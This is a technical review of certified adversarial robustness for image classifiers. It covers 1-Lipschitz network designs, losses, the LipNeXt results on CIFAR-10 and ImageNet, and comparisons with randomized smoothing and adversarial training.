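To enforce the condition, Rahnama and colleagues limit each layer's spectral norm to 1/δ² + 2|ν|/δ, with δ·ν at most 1/4. The values of δ and ν can differ between layers. A matrix test on all these pairs is then meant to yield one pair for the whole network, and so a bound on how far the scores can move. The first and last layers matter most in this test, so the layers between them can have looser limits. One three-layer network had spectral norm limits of 1.76, 2.46 and 1.01.

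The guarantee does not follow from these limits. The proof for a single layer shows that a small spectral norm implies the inequality for ‖Δy‖², but this inequality does not imply the dissipativity condition, although the condition implies the inequality. For example, a layer with W = −I has spectral norm 1, which is below the limit of 1.89 for δ = 0.89 and ν = 0.28. Its output never moves in the same direction as its input, so Δu·Δy is never positive and the condition fails. The matrix test also has a problem in the worked example for a three-layer network. The matrix is supposed to be positive definite, but its upper left 2 × 2 block has 0.03 and 1.24 on the diagonal and −0.5 off the diagonal, so the block's determinant is negative.

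The measurements also contradict the bound. For a network trained on MNIST with overall values δ = 0.89 and ν = 0.28, the formula gives a Lipschitz constant of 1.375, so a perturbation of size 0.1 should move the scores by at most 0.138. Under projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small gradient steps within the perturbation's size limit, the scores moved by 0.244 on average. Rahnama and colleagues list a bound of 0.435 for this case because they multiplied the squared constant by ε instead of ε². With the correct factor, all nine averages they report exceed the bound.

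The product bound still holds, so if training kept each of the three layers to its limit of 1.83, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most about 6.1. The measured amplification of 2.4 is below that. Rahnama and colleagues computed no certified radii, so all other evidence of robustness comes from attacks. On CIFAR-10, the network with the strictest limits classified 51% of images correctly under projected gradient descent with ε = 0.4, compared with 37% for an ordinary network.

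### Penalties, parameterizations and constrained optimizers

A fully connected ReLU layer is 1-Lipschitz if its weight matrix W has a spectral norm of at most 1. Many designs make W orthogonal (WᵀW = I), so all its singular values equal 1 and multiplication by W preserves the length of every vector. Brau and colleagues group the methods by whether they impose the constraint in the loss, the formula for the weights or the optimizer.

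Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, put it in the loss. They penalize each hidden layer by (β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖², where β sets the strength. Minimizing this fully after every training step would cost too much, so they take a single step:

W ← (1 + β)·W − β·W·Wᵀ·W.

The step turns each singular value s into s + β·s·(1 − s²), which is closer to 1 when β is small enough. With β = 0.5, a singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one step and 0.995 after two. Brau and colleagues point out that this is a classical algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal, stopped early. The next training step moves the weights away again, so they stay only approximately orthogonal. Small errors compound with depth. If each of 50 layers has a spectral norm of 1.02, the product of the norms bounds the network's Lipschitz constant only by about 2.7.

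A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, and the sum x + F(x) can double a distance even if F is 1-Lipschitz. Cisse and colleagues replace the sum with a weighted average, α·x + (1 − α)·F(x), with α learned between 0 and 1. They control the last layer only through weight decay, a general penalty on large weights. A Parseval network's Lipschitz constant is therefore not fixed in advance, and certifying the network requires computing the spectral norms after training.

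A parameterization removes the approximation. Training adjusts a free matrix θ, and the layer uses W = Φ(θ), where the function Φ returns a matrix with a spectral norm of at most 1 for every θ. The simplest choice divides θ by its own spectral norm. Two other choices give orthogonal matrices, and both start from A = θ − θᵀ, which satisfies Aᵀ = −A:

- skew-exponential: W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …
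- Cayley: W = (I − A)·(I + A)⁻¹

For the exponential, WᵀW = exp(−A)·exp(A) = I. For the Cayley formula, Wᵀ = (I − A)⁻¹·(I + A), and the factors in WᵀW cancel because they commute. In two dimensions, where A has a single free number a, both formulas give rotations. The exponential rotates by the angle a, and the Cayley formula rotates by 2·arctan(a) in the opposite direction.

Almost-orthogonal layers, or AOL, by Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert, avoid both the series and the matrix inverse. They rescale the columns of θ:

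W = θ·D^(−1/2), where D is diagonal and Dᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |θᵀθ|ᵢⱼ.

In the matrix D − θᵀθ, each diagonal entry equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. A symmetric matrix of this kind has no negative eigenvalue, so ‖θz‖² ≤ zᵀDz for every vector z. Setting z = D^(−1/2)·x gives ‖Wx‖² ≤ ‖x‖², as required. If the columns of θ are orthogonal, the formula only scales them to length 1, and W preserves the length of every vector. Otherwise W shrinks some vectors. For example, if θ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the singular values of W are 1 and 0.41.

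The formulas differ more in convolutional layers, which slide a small block of weights, the kernel, across the image. Such a layer is far too large to invert when written as one matrix. The Cayley version uses the Fourier transform to split the convolution into one small matrix per frequency, but it must then transform the data at every layer, even after training. The skew-exponential version applies the first few terms of the series to each input, which also slows predictions. AOL yields an ordinary kernel that a program can compute once and store.

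All these layers limit one matrix at a time. The Sandwich layer, by Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester, limits two matrices jointly. For ReLU it can be written as

h ↦ √2·Pᵀ·relu(√2·Q·h + b), with P·Pᵀ + Q·Qᵀ = I,

and a version of the Cayley formula produces P and Q from free matrices. The product bound for this layer can be as large as 2, but its true constant never exceeds 1. To see this, let S be the diagonal matrix of ReLU slopes, each between 0 and 1, so that the layer locally multiplies by 2·PᵀSQ. The norm of this matrix is the largest value of 2·Σ sᵢpᵢqᵢ, where p = Py and q = Qx for unit vectors x and y. Each term 2sᵢpᵢqᵢ is at most (pᵢ + qᵢ)²/2. The sum is therefore at most ‖Py + Qx‖²/2, which is at most 1 because the rows of P and Q placed side by side are orthonormal.

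With P = (1, 1)/√2 and Q = (1, −1)/√2, both written as columns, the layer computes relu(x) + relu(−x) = |x|. LipSDP gave the exact constant 1 for this function, while the product bound gave 2. The layer's constant matches LipSDP's because Sandwich layers directly parameterize the networks that pass the LipSDP test.

The last group of methods leaves the network's formula alone and changes the optimizer. Training starts with an orthogonal W. An ordinary step along the gradient G would destroy orthogonality, so the optimizer uses the skew-symmetric matrix K = (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2 and updates

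W ← W·exp(−α·K),

where α is the step size. The exponential is orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so the constraint holds after every step up to rounding. Brau and colleagues know of no such update for convolution kernels. LipNeXt, the largest network family of this kind, avoids them by combining orthogonal matrices with fixed shifts of the image.

### Residual layers from gradient flows

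Rahnama and colleagues concluded that residual connections make a network less robust, because a perturbation of the input passes straight through to the output. That holds for a residual layer x + F(x) with an arbitrary F, where the general bound is 1 plus the constant of F. A special form of F avoids the problem without averaging. Laurent Meunier and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as the convex-potential layer:

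x ↦ x − (2/‖W‖²)·Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

Here ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, and σ is an activation function whose slope lies between 0 and 1. Take two inputs that differ by Δx. The values entering the neurons differ by Δv = WΔx, and the values leaving them differ by some Δs. Write τ for the factor 2/‖W‖². Expanding the squared distance between the outputs gives

‖Δx − τ·WᵀΔs‖² = ‖Δx‖² − 2τ·Δv·Δs + τ²·‖WᵀΔs‖².

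Two facts bound the last two terms. Each entry of Δs lies between 0 and the matching entry of Δv, so Δv·Δs ≥ ‖Δs‖², the inequality on which LipSDP also rests. And ‖WᵀΔs‖² is at most ‖W‖²·‖Δs‖². Together they give

‖Δx − τ·WᵀΔs‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖² − τ·(2 − τ·‖W‖²)·‖Δs‖².

With τ = 2/‖W‖², the bracket is zero and the output distance is at most ‖Δx‖. Any τ between 0 and this value also works, and *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) uses the whole range.

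The formula comes from a differential equation. Let γ be a function whose derivative is σ, and let g(x) be the sum of γ over all entries of Wx + b. Since σ never decreases, γ and g are convex, and the gradient of g is Wᵀσ(Wx + b). The equation dx/dt = −∇g(x), called a gradient flow, moves a point downhill on g. The squared distance between two of its paths changes at the rate −2·Δv·Δs, which is never positive, so this squared distance is a Lyapunov function in the weak sense, as in a contracting system with rate zero. The paths never move apart but need not merge, so the flow does not force all images toward one state.

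Each convex-potential layer is an Euler step, which approximates the flow by moving x by τ times the current velocity. If τ is too large, the step can push two points apart, but keeping τ at or below 2/‖W‖² prevents this. For example, in one dimension with W = 1 and b = 0, the layer with τ = 2 computes x − 2·relu(x) = −|x|, whose slope is 1 for negative x and −1 for positive x. With τ = 3, the slope for positive x would be −2.

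### Why ReLU shrinks gradients and sorting does not

To reach large margins, a 1-Lipschitz network needs gradients of length close to 1. A two-class classifier that predicts by the sign of a 1-Lipschitz score F has a certified radius of |F(x)| at input x. This radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary if the gradient of F has length 1 and points along the line from x to the nearest boundary point, all the way along that line. A shorter gradient makes the certified radius smaller than the true distance.

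ReLU layers tend to shorten the gradient. Backpropagation starts at the score and, at each layer, multiplies the gradient by the neurons' slopes and the transposed weight matrix. An orthogonal matrix preserves the gradient's length, but each neuron with slope 0 sets one coordinate to zero. If each layer removes half of the squared length, about 3% of the length remains after ten layers.

For example, if both weight matrices of a plain ReLU network with one hidden layer have a spectral norm of at most 1, the largest multiple of |x| it can represent is |x|/2. The network has to split the input between a neuron for positive x and another for negative x, and only one of them is on at a time.

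Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse therefore proposed GroupSort in 2019. This activation divides the neurons of a layer into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, it turns the pair (a, b) into (max(a, b), min(a, b)). For any input it only rearranges coordinates, so the gradient keeps its length. A GroupSort network can compute |x| exactly by multiplying x by (1, −1)/√2, sorting the resulting pair, and taking the dot product with (1, −1)/√2. Both weight matrices have norm 1.

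Anil and colleagues also proved that a family of 1-Lipschitz functions on a closed, bounded set can approximate every real-valued 1-Lipschitz function on that set arbitrarily closely if it meets two conditions. The family must contain the pointwise maximum and minimum of any two of its members. It must also contain, for any two points and any two values that differ by at most the distance between the points, a function that takes those values at those points. GroupSort networks with limited weights meet both conditions, but Brau and colleagues note that the proof uses the ℓ∞ norm and does not carry over directly to ℓ2.

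Murari and colleagues proved the ℓ2 result for residual networks with plain ReLU. Suppose that two coordinates of the hidden state hold the values f and g. A convex-potential layer with W = (−1, 1)/√2 and b = 0 maps them to

(f, g) + (1, −1)·relu(g − f) = (max(f, g), min(f, g)).

A single residual ReLU layer can thus sort a pair of values exactly as GroupSort does. Plain ReLU layers with limited weights lose gradient length, and the residual connection prevents this loss.

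The first theorem allows unlimited width and depth. It does not limit the norm of the first linear map and requires only that the network as a whole be 1-Lipschitz, which is hard to enforce in training. The second theorem fixes the width and places linear maps of limited norm between the residual layers, so an ordinary optimizer can train the network.

For two classes, these theorems imply that the constraint does not rule out a good certificate. The signed distance to any decision boundary is 1-Lipschitz, so some network of this type approximates it and certifies almost the full distance, though training may not find that network. With more than two classes, the scores form a vector, and the sources disagree about this case. Murari and colleagues state an extension to vector-valued functions, while Brau and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, the general vector case is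 unknown.

### Losses that enlarge the margin

With L fixed, the certified radius depends only on the margin, and the loss determines which margins training enlarges. The margin M is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so it is negative for a wrong prediction. The hinge loss, max(0, √2·L·ε − M), is zero exactly when the image counts toward certified robust accuracy at ε.

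Most designs use a smoother loss based on the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Prach and Lampert modify it by subtracting an offset m from the correct score and dividing all scores by a temperature t. With two classes, the loss becomes

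t · ln(1 + e^((m − M)/t)).

With the offset, the correct class's logit must exceed every other logit by an extra m before the loss becomes small. A typical value of m is √2·L·ε. As t approaches zero, the loss approaches the hinge loss, max(0, m − M).

The temperature t controls how much images that are already classified correctly influence training. The loss falls by 1/(1 + e^((M − m)/t)) per unit of additional margin. For an image with margin M = 0.6 and offset m = 0, this rate is 0.35 at t = 1 but only 0.0025 at t = 0.1. Training at a high temperature therefore keeps enlarging margins that are already positive, while training at a low temperature concentrates on images that are misclassified or close to the decision boundary. Consistent with this, Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures raise certified robust accuracy at large radii and lower ordinary accuracy.

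Other losses focus training more on images that can't yet be certified. GloRo, by Klas Leino and colleagues, adds an artificial class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε. This class has the highest score exactly when the image can't be certified, so ordinary training with the extra class also increases the number of certified images. Logit annealing gives less weight to images whose margins are already well above the target, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the others.

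*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) explains how the softmax temperature T relates to the Lipschitz constant L. Dividing a trained network's scores by T rescales them without changing any certified radius, but dividing them during training affects what the network learns. Dividing a 1-Lipschitz network's scores by 1/32 gives the scores of a 32-Lipschitz network, so training with a temperature of 1/32 is equivalent to training with L = 32 and an ordinary softmax. Tuning the temperature with L fixed at 1 is therefore equivalent to tuning L.

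The choice of L has a large effect. In the CIFAR-10 experiments without an offset, certified robust accuracy at ε = 36/255 was 56% for L = 1, 62% for L = 4 and under 1% for L = 128, while ordinary accuracy rose steadily with L from 63% to 89%. Part of the drop at L = 128 occurs because the certificate understates the network's robustness. That network still classified 33% of the images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at the much larger ε = 0.5.

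LiST chooses L by calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for instance, 80% of the predictions it makes with probability 0.8 are correct. After each pass through the training images, LiST finds the T that best calibrates the network on held-out images and replaces L with L/T. An overconfident network has T above 1, so L shrinks. Starting values of L from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3% of one another, at about 35 on CIFAR-10.

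Calibration thus makes the choice of L reproducible, but it does not maximize robustness. The calibrated networks averaged 34.5% certified robust accuracy over three runs, while a separate comparison by Chiron and colleagues lists only 25.8% for a network with almost the same L. Adding an offset of 3 to the loss raised certified robust accuracy to 63% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 87% to 77%.

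### Training against the plain product bound

Orthogonal layers and Sandwich layers both build the constraint into the weights. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Simon Kuang and colleagues instead leave the weights unconstrained, compute the product bound K during training and add μ·K to the loss. Every 200 steps they multiply μ by K/L*, where L* is the target bound, so μ grows while K is above L* and shrinks when K is below it. Unlike the Parseval penalty, this penalty acts on a valid bound for the whole network, including the last layer.

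Many sets of weights compute the same function. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights entering a neuron by 10 and dividing those leaving it by 10 keeps the function the same but can greatly change the product bound on its Lipschitz constant. Adding a penalty on the bound makes training favor weights that keep it small, which ordinary training does not do.

Kuang and colleagues prove that minimizing the product bound recovers the true Lipschitz constant in a simple case, where a chain of square matrices without activations multiplies to the identity. The true constant is 1, and the bound reaches its minimum of 1 when every matrix is a multiple of an orthogonal one. Orthogonal layers impose this form from the start.

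Activations are another source of looseness, which a new activation function reduces. It turns each value v into two outputs, λ·cos(v/λ) and λ·sin(v/λ), where the scale λ is learned. The slopes of these outputs are −sin(v/λ) and cos(v/λ), and their squares always add up to 1, so the activation, like sorting, never shortens a small change.

In the first experiment, networks with hidden layers of width 100 classified MNIST digits under ten target Lipschitz constants from 10 to 100. The table gives average training losses for three of the targets. "SDP-based" refers to a residual layer that generalizes the convex-potential layer by replacing ‖W‖² with a diagonal matrix.

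| Method | L* = 10 | L* = 27.8 | L* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound, cosine–sine | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Product bound, ReLU | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Sandwich | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Convex-potential | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| SDP-based | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| AOL | 1.7 × 10⁻² | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

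The cosine–sine network had the lowest loss at seven of the ten targets, and the convex-potential network had the lowest at the three tightest. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% in every case.

The ratios between these losses overstate the differences in robustness. When a single rival class accounts for most of the loss, a small loss ℓ corresponds to a margin of about −ln ℓ. At L* = 100, the cosine–sine network's loss is 2.5 times smaller than Sandwich's, but their estimated margins are close, at 18.6 and 17.7. Dividing these margins by √2·L gives typical radii on training images of about 0.13 for both networks. At L* = 10, the same estimate gives 0.53 for the cosine–sine network and 0.57 for the convex-potential one. The largest radii thus occur at the tightest target, where the new method came fourth. Kuang and colleagues do not report certified robust accuracy, which would settle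 the comparison.

The second experiment favors Kuang and colleagues' method more clearly. They trained autoencoders, which compress an image to a few numbers and reconstruct it from them, on MNIST digits, using between 8 and 128 numbers. They required the whole map to be 1-Lipschitz in a norm that each network learned for itself. At every size, the cosine–sine network's reconstruction error was 12% to 24% lower than that of principal component analysis (PCA), the best linear method. None of the other networks did noticeably better than PCA, and Sandwich, AOL and the ReLU network trained on the product bound mostly did worse. Networks with sorting activations, which also preserve gradient length, did about as well as PCA, so preserving gradient length cannot fully explain the cosine–sine network's advantage.

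These experiments show that a network with a suitable activation can adapt to the product bound during training with little harm to performance. With ReLU, the loss at L* = 10 was six times higher than with the cosine–sine activation. The usual complaint about the bound still holds for networks that were not trained to make it small. The evidence so far comes from small networks on MNIST.

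## How much image accuracy the LipNeXt networks certify

Most 1-Lipschitz networks have been small, but *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them up to two billion weights. Its best CIFAR-10 network classifies 92.7% of test images correctly and certifies 81.7% at ε = 36/255 in the ℓ2 norm. On ImageNet the figures are 57.0% and 41.2%. These appear to be the highest scores of any 1-Lipschitz network at that radius as of late 2026. The October 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues covers LipNeXt but no later image classifier with better scores, and LiST (July 2026) reached 63% on CIFAR-10.

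### How LipNeXt works

LipNeXt keeps its weight matrices orthogonal with the optimizer step described above, W ← W·exp(−α·K). Computing the full matrix exponential at every step would be too slow, so the optimizer usually uses only the first terms of its series. These are accurate enough because large networks train with small steps, which keep the update A = −α·K small. If the square root of the sum of A's squared entries is below 0.05, the optimizer uses I + A + A²/2, which stretches a vector by at most about one part in five million. Larger updates get one or two more terms, and very large ones get the full exponential. The errors still add up over thousands of steps, so after each pass through the training images the optimizer replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Without this correction, certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

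Inside the network, an image is a grid of positions, each holding one number per channel. A LipNeXt layer transforms the grid X into

σ(M·Rᵀ·S(R·(X + p)) + b).

The orthogonal matrices R and M mix the channels at each position, p is a learned code that marks the positions, and b is a bias. S shifts one sixteenth of the channels up by one position, another sixteenth down, another left and another right, and leaves the rest in place. Values shifted off one edge of the grid reappear at the opposite edge, so S only rearranges numbers. None of these operations changes the distance between two inputs.

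The activation σ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others alone. With suitable matrices around it, it can sort pairs as GroupSort does. Rotate the pair (a, b) to get (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2, take the absolute value of the first number, and rotate back. The result is

((a + b + |a − b|)/2, (a + b − |a − b|)/2) = (max(a, b), min(a, b)).

After the last layer, the network replaces each channel with the ℓ2 norm of its values across all positions, which cannot increase distances either. A final 1-Lipschitz layer then computes the scores. Training uses a 16-bit number format and a margin loss that acts on all rival classes at once. The number format matters because certificates assume exact arithmetic, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives examples where rounding invalidates them.

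Only the shifts move information between positions. When Hu and colleagues removed them, ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel also lowered it, to 79.0%, perhaps because the network then loses information about position.

### Why a norm-preserving convolution is a shift

LipNeXt networks use shifts instead of the usual convolutions because of a theorem. Hu and colleagues state that a single-channel convolution with wraparound at the edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign.

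The reason is easiest to see for a row of pixels and a kernel (a, b, c). If the input is a single pixel of value 1, the output is a copy of the kernel, so a² + b² + c² must equal 1. If the input has a second pixel of value 1 two places to the right, its squared length is 2. The output is then two copies of the kernel that overlap only where c meets a, and its squared length is 2 + 2ac. The two squared lengths must be equal, so ac = 0. Similarly, if any kernel had more than one nonzero entry, two pixels could be placed so that only its first and last nonzero entries overlap. The product of those entries would have to be zero, which is impossible, so the kernel can have only one nonzero entry. The same argument works in two dimensions if the entries are ordered row by row.

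The published proof uses the Fourier transform, and its last step has a gap. That step relies on the kernel's entries adding up to 1 or −1 and their squares adding up to 1, but the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) meets both conditions and is not a shift. The overlap argument closes the gap when the image is at least twice as wide and twice as high as the kernel. Some size condition is necessary, because on a ring of four pixels the kernel (1, 1, 1, −1)/2 preserves every length but is not a shift.

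With several channels there are many more norm-preserving convolutions, including the Cayley layers described earlier. The combination RᵀSR in LipNeXt is one of them, because R mixes the channels before and after the shift. It needs no Fourier transform.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results that Hu and colleagues report, in percent. BRONet, by Bo-Han Lai and colleagues, is a 2025 network with orthogonal convolutions. "Generated" means the training set included images from a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into pictures.

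| Network | Weights | Generated | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136M | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| Convex-potential | 236M | no | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| BRONet | 68M | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64M | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet's layers | 68M | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
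| LipNeXt | 256M | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

At similar size and without generated images, LipNeXt beats BRONet in certified accuracy by 0.6 points at the smallest radius and 3.4 at the largest. AOL is still better at 108/255, but its clean accuracy is 10 points lower. Making LipNeXt four times larger on the original 50,000 images raises clean accuracy but lowers certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Adding generated images removes this problem and helps most at the largest radius. For the 256M network, they add 6.0 points at 36/255 and 11.6 at 108/255. Doubling the network again mainly improves clean accuracy and adds less than one point of certified accuracy at each of the two larger radii.

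ImageNet is harder, with 1,000 classes and much larger images. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to certify a useful share of its images without randomness. The paper's network, LiResNet, uses linear residual layers x + Conv(x). Each such layer is a single convolution, so its spectral norm gives a much tighter bound on the layer's Lipschitz constant than 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of Conv.

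| Network | Weights | Generated | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Clean | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt network for each radius, so no single network has both 57.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1. LipNeXt's lead at radius 1 is large, but the only other network compared there has a fortieth as many weights. At radius 36/255, the LipNeXt with 2 billion weights is only half a percentage point ahead of a BRONet with 86 million weights that was trained with generated images. Training LipNeXt with generated ImageNet pictures might widen the gap, but nobody has published such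 a network.

The evidence that size helps comes mostly from a smaller test on 400 of the ImageNet classes. With 32 layers, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, or about 1.8 points each time the number of weights doubled. Depth helped less. At a width of 2,048 channels, accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.9% with 64, but more layers did not raise it further. On all 1,000 classes, doubling the weights from one to two billion added 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at radius 36/255. At 1.3 points per doubling, certifying half of the test images at radius 1 would take about 21 more doublings, so increasing size alone is unpromising.

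### What the radii mean in pixels

An ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or 0.141, allows each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to change by 0.65 brightness levels out of 255 if the change is spread evenly. A radius of 72/255 allows 1.3 levels. Turning a single black pixel white changes three values by 1 each on a 0-to-1 scale, a change of ℓ2 length 1.73, which none of the certificates in the tables covers.

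On ImageNet, the same radius is smaller relative to the image. An image of the usual size, 224 by 224 pixels, has 150,528 values, so a radius of 1 amounts to 0.66 levels per value and a radius of 36/255 to 0.09.

These changes are tiny, but the ResNet-56 in Brau and colleagues' example lost its whole margin at about half the smallest radius in the tables.

### Comparison with randomized smoothing and adversarial training

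Randomized smoothing certifies far more of ImageNet. It too rests on a Lipschitz bound. Let p(x) be the probability that a classifier returns a certain class after one adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to x, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/s, as Brau and colleagues explain, no matter how irregular the classifier is. A class with p above 1/2 keeps its majority until Φ⁻¹(p) has fallen to zero, so the certified radius is

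r = s · Φ⁻¹(p).

With s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, r is 1.16. A program has to estimate p by sampling. Even if all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same class, a program that allows an error probability of 0.001 can only conclude that p is at least 0.9993, which limits r to 3.2·s.

Ordinary classifiers handle noisy images badly, so the strongest smoothed classifiers first clean each noisy copy with a single step of a diffusion model. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) describes and improves this method. The cleaned image differs from the original wherever the diffusion model misjudged the noise, so Hedayatnia and colleagues train the classifier on the noise that causes the most harmful errors. Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 and certified 71% of ImageNet test images at radius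 0.5 and 54% at radius 1. LipNeXt certifies 22.4% at radius 1 and 41.2% at radius 36/255. The second figure is also well below Carlini and colleagues' result, because images certified at radius 0.5 are certified at every smaller radius too.

Smoothing has improved since. A large s allows large radii but makes images harder to recognize, which lowers accuracy at small radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses one smoothed model to choose s for each image and a second to classify it. The certificate holds within the radius where both the choice of s and the class provably stay the same, and the two models' error probabilities add up. The method raised certified accuracy over earlier work by a relative 17% on ImageNet at radius 1 and 16% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, but needs about 60% more computation per prediction.

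Much of smoothing's advantage comes from using large pretrained classifiers, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network has to be trained from scratch. LipNeXt, however, avoids smoothing's sampling error and the thousands of runs smoothing needs per image. Because of those runs, researchers usually test smoothing on no more than 1,000 images, and for ImageNet often on 500, which is 1% of the validation set. Testing on so few images introduces an error of about 2 points, which is far too small to explain the gap.

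Adversarial training is harder to compare with LipNeXt because its best results use a different norm and come without a guarantee. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 record of 74% empirical robust accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, for a network trained on 300 million generated images. A perturbation that shifts every value by 8/255 has ℓ2 length 1.74, about 12 times LipNeXt's ℓ2 budget of 36/255. LipNeXt's certificate at 36/255 guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.65/255. Robustness at the ℓ∞ budget does not imply robustness at the ℓ2 budget either, since changing a single value by 36/255 stays within the ℓ2 budget but far exceeds the ℓ∞ one.

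Adversarial training is also approaching a limit. The paper on the 74% network fits a curve to its results and estimates that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, a billion times as many as the paper's largest training run.

### Too little capacity or too little data

A network whose scores cannot change quickly might be unable to fit the training images. Chiron and colleagues point out that where the correct class changes sharply over a short distance, a network with a low Lipschitz constant can only approximate the change with a more gradual one. The ImageNet results are consistent with underfitting, because larger networks improved both clean and certified accuracy.

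Limited capacity does not explain the results on CIFAR-10. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained 1-Lipschitz networks for 3,000 passes over the 50,000 training images, without the usual random crops and flips. A fully connected network of AOL layers had enough capacity to certify nearly all the training images even at radius 1, but it did much worse on test images. The architecture does not prevent generalization either. By changing only the loss, Prach and Lampert trained the same 1-Lipschitz architecture to either 93.2% clean accuracy with 0% certified accuracy, or 76.8% clean accuracy with 61.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255.

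They therefore blame a shortage of data. On subsets of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set raised certified robust accuracy at 36/255 by about 5 points, with total computation held fixed. Extra computation on the same images helped much less.

Generated images raise accuracy less than this rate implies. LipNeXt uses generated images from an earlier project. According to Prach and Lampert, that project produced a million images and filtered them with a model trained on 940 million images. Adding a million images to 50,000 is 4.4 doublings, which would add 22 points at 5 points per doubling, but LipNeXt's 256M network gained 6. Some of the shortfall is expected because the curve has to flatten as accuracy nears 100%, but generated images probably also add less new information than real ones.

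Prach and Lampert construct an extreme case that shows why robustness can need so much more data. Each input has many coordinates equal to 1 or −1, plus one tiny coordinate whose sign is the label. The label is also an arbitrary function of the large coordinates. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny coordinate alone and always be right. An attacker can erase that coordinate with a tiny perturbation, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary function, which requires training examples of a good share of all combinations. For any number n of training examples, inputs slightly longer than log₂ n coordinates are enough to keep the average robust accuracy of every learning method below 51%, although a perfectly robust classifier exists.

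CIFAR-10 shares some of this structure. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving 2% of the variance. An ordinary network still reached 85% test accuracy on what remained. After they added back the 16 directions with the most variance, ordinary accuracy was 86% but certified robust accuracy was only 35%, compared with 94% and 62% on full images. Ordinary networks evidently rely on faint patterns that a small perturbation can wipe out.

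### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A theorem by Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, puts a lower limit on size. Suppose that a network with p adjustable parameters fits n training examples with d coordinates each, and that the labels contain random noise with variance s². If the network's mean squared error on the training examples is below the noise level, at s² − η or less, then with high probability

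L ≥ (η/s) · √(nd/p),

up to constant and logarithmic factors. Merely fitting the examples takes about n parameters. Fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n or d takes about nd.

The proof uses the fact that, in high dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant on most of the data. If labels are randomly 1 or −1, the probability that one fixed function fits all n of them is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For one of these to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound. The bound is nearly the best possible, because a function with a smooth bump at each training example, whose height is the example's label, takes d + 1 numbers per example.

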